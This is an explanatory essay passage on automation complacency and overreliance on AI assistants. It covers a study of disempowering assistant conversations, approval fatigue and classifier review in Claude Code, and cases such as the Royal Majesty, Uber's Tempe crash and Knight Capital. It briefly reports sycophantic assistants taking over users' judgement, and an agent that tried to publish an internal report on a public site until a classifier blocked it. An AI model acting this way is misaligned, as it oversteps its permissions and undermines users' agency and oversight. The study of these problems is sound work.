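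The researchers also looked for circumstances that might make these outcomes more likely. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and one in 2,500 showed severe dependence on the assistant. Some dependent users asked it whether they should shower or eat first. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential was more common in conversations with these signs, but this doesn't show that dependence causes the distortions. A crisis could make someone both depend on an assistant and misread what is happening.

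### Why potential isn't proof of harm

Sharma and colleagues compare an AI assistant to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness. The doctor could therefore disempower the patient, but whether that happens depends on what the doctor does. Similarly, a person who asks Claude to write a difficult message isn't necessarily disempowered, because the message may express exactly what they mean.

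Signs of regret are better evidence of harm, but they don't give a reliable rate. Many people who regret a message will never tell the assistant, and people with false beliefs may not realise anything is wrong. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low. But people also regret messages they write themselves, and without a comparison group, the study can't show that they regret Claude's messages more often.

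Rating errors also matter because severe cases are so rare. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for beliefs, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the reported rate. The model's ratings were within one level of people's ratings over 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale because it counts a moderate case rated as severe as a match. The researchers say the study offers a broad picture, not precise estimates.

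### Whether the problem is growing

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

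The rise was gradual, so Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about the same time probably doesn't fully explain it. Personal subjects also became more common in the rated conversations, but that can't be the whole explanation because the rate rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more comfortable discussing their problems with an assistant, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings.

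Better models could produce such a rise without any change in how people seek advice. Suppose 1,000 users each rate a conversation, 300 of them because the assistant failed at a simple task, and 40 of the 1,000 conversations have disempowerment potential, a rate of 4%. If the next model fails less often and only 100 users rate a conversation for that reason, there are 800 rated conversations. If 40 conversations with that potential are still among them, the rate is 5%.

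Reports of AI incidents have a similar weakness. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 incidents, of which 147 (11%) counted as overreliance. These involve AI systems of every kind, so they can't show how much overreliance on assistants in particular has grown. The labels are also uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' answers and agreed with the models on 78, but disagreed with about three in ten of their overreliance labels. According to the description of this sample, the models had labelled half of the incidents as overreliance, but the share in the published figures is 37%.

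The labels may be good enough to describe a broad trend, as Ibrahim and colleagues set out to do, but they don't support precise comparisons between years. A rise in reports could also mean that journalists had become more interested in AI's failures.

### How training on approval can reward dependence

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment. The share of positive ratings was below average when a conversation contained signs that the user had acted against their values, but above average when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

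These ratings matter because developers commonly use people's preferences to train assistants. They train a *preference model* to predict which of several replies people will like best, then adjust the assistant to produce replies that this model scores highly. Suppose a user wants to end a relationship and asks for help with the message. One reply is a finished draft, and another asks what the user wants the other person to understand. If people who rate the replies straight away prefer the draft, training will make such drafts more common, and the score will not reflect any regret a user feels a week after sending one.

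Training on human preferences can encourage the behaviour that makes assistants easy to rely on. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that this training can increase sycophancy, and that raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgement, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 32 replies to each. They then had a preference model choose the best reply from larger and larger sets. If the model favoured disempowering replies, it should have chosen them more often as the sets grew, but their share hardly changed.

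The preference model results are weaker evidence of a problem than the user ratings. Anthropic trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it neither encouraged the assistant to take over people's decisions nor discouraged it. The results also come from artificial conversations, and the model that judged the replies sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, but it doesn't expect that decline alone to solve the problem, because users themselves often ask for the verdicts and scripts.

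### What developers ask of their models

Developers also train models on written principles, which could counteract the pull of short-term approval. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the guidance around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves", and reports that the new version includes a default on supporting human agency.

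OpenAI had already written about an earlier version of its Model Spec, in *sharing the latest model spec*, that models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

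One difficult case is a user who wants Claude or ChatGPT to write every message to a new partner. OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of its approach, and this user clearly wants a finished message. Supporting the user's agency, however, might mean asking what they want to say. The right reply probably depends on how many messages the assistant has already written for them. OpenAI also said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

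Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets the standard that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. When people come to Claude for emotional support, it should provide it while helping them find other support in their lives. This standard would rule out many of the messages that users regretted, but it is difficult to apply because the model has to predict the regret, often from a single conversation with someone who seems pleased.

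HumanAgencyBench, a 2025 benchmark by Sturgeon and others, measures how often assistants support human agency. It tests, among other things, whether a model asks clarifying questions, encourages learning and leaves important decisions to the user. Sturgeon and others found low to moderate support among the assistants they tested. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. The benchmark predates both companies' latest documents, so these results can't show whether the new rules work. It also scores replies to simulated users, so a model could score well by telling users the decision is theirs, even if real people would still follow its advice.

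### When deferring is a sensible choice

One reply to these worries is that people have always deferred to advisers who know more than they do. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when a system is statistically better than the person. Someone who solves 46% of a set of puzzles alone would do well to accept every answer from an assistant that solves 95% of them. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to an assistant isn't disempowering in itself, and that the high ratings might reflect a real and lasting wish to defer.

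This reply is persuasive for factual questions that the assistant usually answers correctly, provided the user knows roughly how often it is right. Shaw and Nave's participants seem not to have known this, since their confidence rose even though the AI was wrong about half the time.

The argument for relying on an AI assistant is less persuasive for many personal questions, because the assistant often knows less about the situation than the user does. If a woman asks whether her husband is manipulating her, the assistant has only her account of a few events, while she has known him for years. It may know more than she does about manipulation in general and can tell her what to look for. But its judgment of him can't be much better than her description, and a sycophantic assistant may just repeat the opinion she started with.

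People can also reasonably delegate things they could do themselves. Someone who finds it painful to write to an estranged brother may want a draft, read it carefully and decide that it says what they mean. This person isn't disempowered by Sharma and colleagues' definition. Under that definition, losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless a person needs the skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. It is less clear that people can lose the skill of working out what to say to their own family without being disempowered.

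Insisting that people decide for themselves also has drawbacks. Many of the people who rely most heavily on Claude are in serious distress. Sharma and colleagues argue that safety should come first for a person in acute crisis, and that trying to maximise their independence could do harm if it delayed the help they need.

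## Why people stop checking a system they supervise

A person who supervises an autopilot, a self-driving car or an AI agent has to notice problems while the system keeps acting, unlike someone reading an assistant's draft. People often start this kind of work carefully and then check less and less. Researchers call this *complacency* when people check less than the system's error rate and the stakes warrant.

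### How checking comes to seem pointless

A reliable system makes few errors for its supervisor to find, and each check that finds nothing is evidence that the next won't either. Under the checking rule, the next check therefore seems less worthwhile. For the insurance clerk, a check costs $10 and an undetected error costs $500, so a check is worthwhile only if it has more than a 2% chance of finding an error.

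Suppose the clerk starts with no idea what that chance is. A standard formula, the rule of succession, gives an estimate of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* checks that found nothing. The estimate is about 8% after ten such checks and 2% after 48, at which point the clerk has no financial reason to keep checking.

If the system is wrong 1% of the time, a clerk is right to stop checking. But suppose it is wrong 5% of the time and a check catches 80% of its errors. Each check then has a 4% chance of finding an error, so the clerk should continue. About one clerk in seven would still find nothing in the first 48 checks and stop. Because these clerks no longer check, they won't discover their mistake or notice if a software update makes the system worse.

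Most supervisors also have other work, and checking the system takes time away from it. If they neglect that work, the effects are visible, but a machine that is running properly looks the same whether or not anyone is watching.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that such complacency affects performance. They had 40 people fly a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

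After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied, so they were able to spot the failures but did so less often when they had other tasks. Varying reliability may have helped by reminding people that the automation could fail.

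Bainbridge claims that people can't watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. People performed well when monitoring was their only task, but each session lasted only about that long, so the result doesn't refute the claim. Missed failures also don't prove complacency in the strict sense, because someone who neglects the gauges to keep the aircraft on target may be dividing their attention sensibly.

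In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone doesn't overcome it. This may be because experts, though they know more about what can go wrong, have also seen the system work properly many more times.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

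The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, traced the error to a loose cable. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the connection to the ship's GPS antenna began to fail about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite data, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and compass heading. The estimates did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship sideways.

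The receiver, in a chart room behind the bridge's main console, chirped for one second and from then on displayed the small letters "DR" and "SOL". The autopilot didn't detect the change, so the map on the bridge still showed the ship on its planned track. The ship drifted off that track by an average of about half a mile an hour, and nobody noticed for more than 30 hours.

| Time | What the officers could have noticed | What they did |
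|---|---|---|
| 9 June, from about 13:10 | "DR" and "SOL" on the GPS display | Copied positions from this display every hour without noticing the letters |
| The following hours | A growing gap between the GPS and Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | Did not compare the two systematically |
| 10 June, 18:45 to 19:20 | No visual confirmation of the first buoy marking the route to Boston | Assumed that an object on the radar was the buoy; it was probably a different one 15 miles away |
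| Soon after 20:30 | High red lights that ships on the correct route don't normally see | Acknowledged the lookouts' report but took no action |
| By 21:45 | No sign of the second buoy | Told the captain they had seen it |
| Perhaps from 21:45 | Water much shallower than expected | Got no warning, because the depth alarm was still on its harbour setting |
| Soon after 22:10 | Blue and white water ahead | Acknowledged the report but took no action |

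The ship ran aground at 22:25. The officers had checked its position throughout the voyage, and if they kept to the hourly schedule, they read the GPS display more than 30 times after it failed. But they marked the chart with positions from the GPS, so the chart agreed with the GPS even when both were wrong.

An automatic check failed for a similar reason. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and was supposed to sound an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same speed and compass data, so they agreed.

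Comparing the GPS with the Loran-C receiver could have exposed the error. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found a difference of about one mile. If the ship had drifted at a steady rate, the difference should have been about 14 miles by then. Loran-C gave the correct position after the grounding, and investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the GPS against Loran-C.

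When the GPS had lost its signal on earlier voyages, this usually set off the autopilot's loud alarm and made the map jump around, so a steady map and no alarm seemed to the officers to mean that the GPS was working. It had been reliable for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought this might have led them to believe that they no longer needed two independent sources for their position. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

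Complacency explains the first 30 hours better than the last two, when the second officer still trusted the map despite having several reports that didn't fit it. He told the captain that he had seen the second buoy, and his reason for saying so was that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". His behavior is closer to the strong kind of automation bias than to complacency. The NTSB also blamed poor training and the design of the equipment. A louder alarm that someone had to switch off would probably have ended the problem on the first afternoon.

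### The death in Tempe

The officers on the *Royal Majesty* had more than a day to notice their error, but supervisors of a self-driving car may have only a few seconds. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take control in an emergency.

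The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's data and cameras:

- About 6 seconds before the impact, the operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.
- At 5.6 seconds, the car detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle. It later switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and ignored her earlier movements each time it changed the label.
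- At 1.2 seconds, the car recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, because of concerns about false alarms, and it gave the operator no warning.
- At about 1 second, the operator looked up.
- At 0.2 seconds, the car sounded an alert.
- At 0.02 seconds, the operator began to steer. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected the woman, and full braking would have stopped it in about 70 feet. An operator who took 1.5 seconds to react could have stopped in time by noticing her three seconds before the impact. The woman is visible on the dashboard video for only about two seconds, but investigators who went to the site at the same time of night could see much further than the video suggests. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or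 make it less severe.

The operator had looked away many times before without consequences. That night, she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same section of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds and nothing happened. The wider record was reassuring too. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its test fleet had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and the Uber car had hit something in only two of them.

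Like the ship's officers, the operator had seen the system warn of a failure. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that its automation was disengaging, and she took the wheel three seconds later. She may have come to expect a warning whenever she needed to take over, but the car gave none when it began to delay braking.

One could fairly call watching television at work misconduct rather than a lapse of attention. The NTSB names the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also calls such prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". These judgements are compatible, because the automation made it possible to be distracted for that long. A driver who looked away from the road for 26.5 seconds in an ordinary car would very likely have crashed. But we can learn little from this case about operators who try to keep monitoring a system and find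 that they can't.

Uber also supervised its operators poorly. It originally put two people in each test car and later removed one. A camera recorded the operator, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings, so managers were unlikely to find out if someone was looking at a phone. Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving. After the crash, it restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

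### Approval prompts in coding agents

One way to keep supervisors involved is to make the system ask before it acts. AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, often work this way. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users couldn't let an action through by looking away, but they could still click "approve" without reading the request.

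Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. It also reports that about half of active command-line users had created rules to approve certain commands in advance, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

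An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show that people have stopped checking. If one command in 100 is unacceptable, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. Anthropic contrasts the 97% figure with the 39% of Claude's proposed plans that users reject. This shows that users don't approve everything, but the two rates measure different things. Users may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, but they seldom have a reason to reject a harmless command.

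An experiment using commands known to be dangerous provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what was described to them as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they responded to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not cause anything dangerous to run.

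Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic then compared them with *auto mode*, in which an AI classifier reviews commands in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate didn't change. This fits the idea that uneventful checks make people less careful. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

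Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work. Others may not have recognised the danger, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment with nothing of theirs in it. A comparison group told to look for dangerous commands would have shown how many of them people could recognise when they tried.

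These testers would probably also have added little as a second check behind the classifier, since they blocked only six of the 116 commands it allowed (about 5%). But people may do better on their own projects. In its earlier account, Anthropic found that when the classifier missed a harmful action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. A user who asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) knows whether they meant it to overwrite the project's history, but the testers were working in somebody else's environment and lacked that knowledge.

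Anthropic published these results to justify a product change. From 14 August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, and in October it announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps. It also has a commercial interest in letting Claude work longer without interruption, and reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. The experiment is still worth taking seriously because it had a large sample and found a wide gap between people and the classifier. But it shows only that the classifier did better than these testers, who can't stand in for a careful reviewer.

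An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. The company called this a substantial improvement for people who had switched off the prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully reviewed every action. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Evidence from actual use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session.

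In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The user then has to judge commands that the classifier has already blocked, perhaps after hours of paying no attention to the work. In this respect the user resembles Bainbridge's operator, who takes over when the automatic system fails. Users might take these prompts more seriously because they are rare, but the experiment doesn't test this.

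### Checking steps or checking results

People who automatically approve an agent's actions may still be supervising it by checking what it produces. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code use before auto mode became the default, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

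Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the more frequent interruptions as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

The two trends don't clearly show that experienced users watch the agent actively. A user who approves actions one at a time can redirect the agent by refusing one, but a user who approves them automatically has to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more human input. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their interruption rate nearly doubles, but 91%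 of their turns still run without interruption.

Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In 32% of cases, users wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others stopped it because they had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. To measure vigilance, researchers would need to know how many of the agent's errors users missed, and neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate shows this.

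Checking less is reasonable if the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with people adjusting sensibly to a better system, although the success ratings came from Claude itself.

Checking results can also be more effective than checking steps. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to write a program and introduces a bug in one of them. Reviewing every step for 15 seconds takes 25 minutes, and a reviewer as inattentive as the average tester would have about a 14% chance of noticing the bug. If a set of tests takes five minutes to run and catches 80% of such bugs, a developer who approves the steps automatically and runs the tests will spend less time and find far more bugs.

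This works only if the developer can see the error in the result and can still undo the damage. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt. If the upload had gone through, someone who checked only whether colleagues could open the report would have found nothing wrong, and deleting it later wouldn't have helped if outsiders had already copied it.

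Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and a user who checks only the final result will discover them too late to prevent them. It would be sensible to let the agent take reversible steps freely and have it ask the user before taking any others. The user would then see fewer prompts and have a better reason to read each one, because it would be more likely to matter.

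The check also has to be independent of the system. The officers on the *Royal Majesty* checked the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the GPS receiver that had failed. A developer who lets an agent write both a program and its tests can make a similar mistake. If the agent misinterprets what the program should do, the tests may contain the same error, and the program will pass them.

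Results are often harder to check outside software. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, but a lawyer checking whether a contract protects a client may have to read the whole thing. Anthropic notes that verifying an agent's work in law, medicine and finance may take considerable effort. People in these fields might respond by supervising agents more closely, or they might skip the check because it takes so long. If they skip it, they would be less likely than a developer to find out soon that something was wrong.

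## Taking control back within seconds or minutes

A person who notices that an automatic system has failed may have only seconds to take over from it. A takeover has five steps:

1. Notice the failure, or the system's request for help.
2. Understand the situation.
3. Choose an action.
4. Carry it out.
5. Stabilise the system by watching the result and correcting it until it is steady.

Suppose a driver is reading a tablet while the car drives itself along a motorway, and the lane markings disappear at roadworks. The car sounds a chime. The driver drops the tablet, takes the wheel, looks up, sees a lorry moving into the lane ahead, decides to brake instead of changing lanes, brakes, and holds the car steady at the lower speed.

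This driver had both hands on the wheel before seeing the lorry. People can reach for the controls as soon as they hear the chime, because every takeover requires that, whatever its cause. But the chime doesn't give them the information they need to understand the situation. A sensor in the steering wheel can detect the driver's hands, but not whether the driver knows about the lorry. In a 2000 talk, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley similarly separated detecting a failure from understanding the state of the system.

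### Recovering after a system has made the decisions

People take longer to understand a situation when they haven't been making the decisions. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. They varied how much of the decision the program made, then had it fail. When the program had been deciding more for them, people took longer to make decisions after the failure and had lower *situation awareness*, meaning knowledge of what is going on around them and what it implies.

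Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lose awareness because they shift from active to passive processing, though they may also just stop watching. Someone who plans a route has to compare roads and remember why one is better, while someone who follows a satnav can watch the same junctions go by without comparing anything, and may not know which way to turn when the signal drops out. If this explanation is right, people would need to make some of the decisions themselves, because watching the display wouldn't be enough.

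### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was the time from the car's request, or from the event that required a takeover, to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The average was 2.72 seconds. Averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

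At 70 mph a car travels 31.3 metres a second, so it covers about 85 metres in the 2.72 seconds the average driver takes to begin responding. Suppose a stationary car is seven seconds ahead, or 219 metres away, when the chime sounds. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 70 metres, so a driver who only brakes has to start within about 4.8 seconds. The average driver has about two seconds to spare, but a driver who takes six seconds hits the stationary car at about 52 mph.

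The table shows how much various conditions lengthened the average takeover when researchers compared them within the same study.

| Condition | Extra time | Extra distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Request only visible, compared with one drivers can hear* | 1.41 s | 44 m |
| Long time available, compared with short | 1.35 s | 42 m |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s | 42 m |
| Eyes closed, compared with staying alert* | 1.19 s | 37 m |
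| First takeover, compared with second | 1.00 s | 31 m |
| No request, compared with a request | 0.58 s | 18 m |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 s | 15 m |
| Looking at something hands-free | 0.29 s | 9 m |

*Five or fewer studies.

Most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, and people get faster with repeated takeovers. A driver responding to a first takeover request will therefore probably be slower than the overall average. The studies' averages also left out drivers who never reacted, and only five of the studies used a real car.

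Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and an average can hide them. If 2% of drivers take longer than 4.8 seconds, 20 of every 1,000 takeovers in the example end in a collision, even if the average is 2.72 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer, but they caution against using their results to decide how much warning is safe.

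A slow takeover isn't necessarily bad, because drivers with more time use some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their position. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues describe, drivers with three seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average to take over, leaving 1.86 seconds, while drivers with seven seconds took 3.04, leaving 3.96. Very fast responses can be dangerous, because people who are short of time sometimes brake or swerve too hard.

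Liang (2025), writing about cars that let drivers look away until they have to take over, cites the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues for the finding that drivers given more time take over more slowly but perform better. Zhang and colleagues, however, measured only how long drivers took to take over. They cite earlier work, including a review of eleven studies, to support the claim that drivers perform better.

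It is less clear how attentive drivers are when a takeover begins. In cars that steer and control their speed but require the driver to watch the road, some studies have found that drivers look away much more when the automation is on. But Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the findings on this as mixed.

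### Air France 447

A takeover can also fail when the person reacts immediately. The French air accident investigators, the BEA, describe such a case in their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). An Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. At 2:10:05 the speed readings became unreliable, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected.

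One co-pilot said "I have the controls" and began to fly by hand. The investigators call this a normal, learned reflex. Neither pilot yet knew why the autopilot had disconnected, and 11 seconds passed before the other said "we've lost the speeds".

Taking control before finding the cause was right, since pilots are supposed to steady the aircraft before diagnosing a fault. But the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. He may have been startled, or trying to correct an apparent loss of about 300 feet. His colleague read out the messages on the display, which did not include a warning that the speed readings were wrong. The colleague then noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent, but went back to looking for the fault when the nose came down a little.

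Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began to sound continuously. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of those 46 seconds. In a stall, air meets the wings at too steep an angle for them to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose. Neither pilot ever mentioned the stall warning, and the co-pilot applied full thrust but kept pulling up. BEA suggests he may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast.

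The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection. The aircraft was soon falling at around 10,000 feet a minute, and he had missed the events that would have explained why. The stall warning had stopped because the speed data were no longer valid. When the co-pilot later pushed the nose down, the data became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to bring the problem back. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

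The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but by the time it recovered, the climb had become more dangerous than the original fault. The pilots had not been neglecting their work, since they had changed course two minutes earlier, probably to avoid bad weather. Better monitoring would therefore not have been enough, because they also needed to know how to keep the aircraft steady without reliable speeds. BEA attributes part of the failure to a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude.

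Neither pilot called for the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed. BEA's study of similar events suggests that other crews didn't perform the procedure's emergency manoeuvre either, so it is hard to attribute the omission to these two pilots alone.

### When the machine is faster than its operators

The co-pilots had about a minute before the aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly normally. Some machines do a great deal of damage in much less time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished. He argued that people need the information that tells them when to stop a machine, as well as the ability to stop it. He compared people without that information to a patient who can't stand because they can't feel the position of their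 limbs, even though their muscles work. He concluded that if a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for people to intervene, they had better be sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want.

The failure of a trading system at Knight Capital, an American broker, tests this argument well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings. Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched this function on. Programmers had also moved the counter that the old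 function used to detect when an order was complete.

When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and eventually lost more than $460 million on them, an average of about $10 million for every minute the program ran.

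Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, but couldn't quickly find the source. The technology team looked for the fault while the program kept trading. It was natural to suspect the new code, which had just gone into use, and in one attempted fix the team removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then started running the old function too, which made the problem worse.

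Wiener was right about speed. On average, Knight built up about $2.5 million in positions every second. The account that received them had a $2 million limit, so it could have passed the limit in under a second, before anyone could read the screen. Even if staff had stopped the program after five minutes, Knight would have lost about $51 million at the average rate of loss.

But Knight's staff did have time to prevent most of the loss. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning an error that involved the old function. Nobody acted on the emails, which Knight hadn't designed as alerts. Once trading began, staff could have disconnected the program without finding the faulty server, as long as they knew that the program was building up billions of dollars in unwanted positions. Knight had no procedure for halting the program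 when it behaved abnormally, and the SEC says the firm's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Wiener's argument is therefore incomplete without a distinction between the information needed to stop a machine and the information needed to repair it. Knight's staff knew enough to stop the program but went looking for what they needed to repair it. Stopping it would have delayed customers' orders, and the program handled at least 1% of trading in listed US shares. A person who has to weigh that disruption during an emergency will probably hesitate, which is a reason to decide beforehand what should trigger a stop.

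His advice to get the purpose right also wouldn't have been enough. Knight wanted the program to fill customers' orders and stop, and the new code did this correctly on seven servers. A second technician checking the installation might have prevented the failure. An automatic limit on the firm's total positions could have contained it even if no one understood the cause. Knight had position limits but hadn't connected them to anything that would block further orders.

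### Whether more automation makes recovery worse

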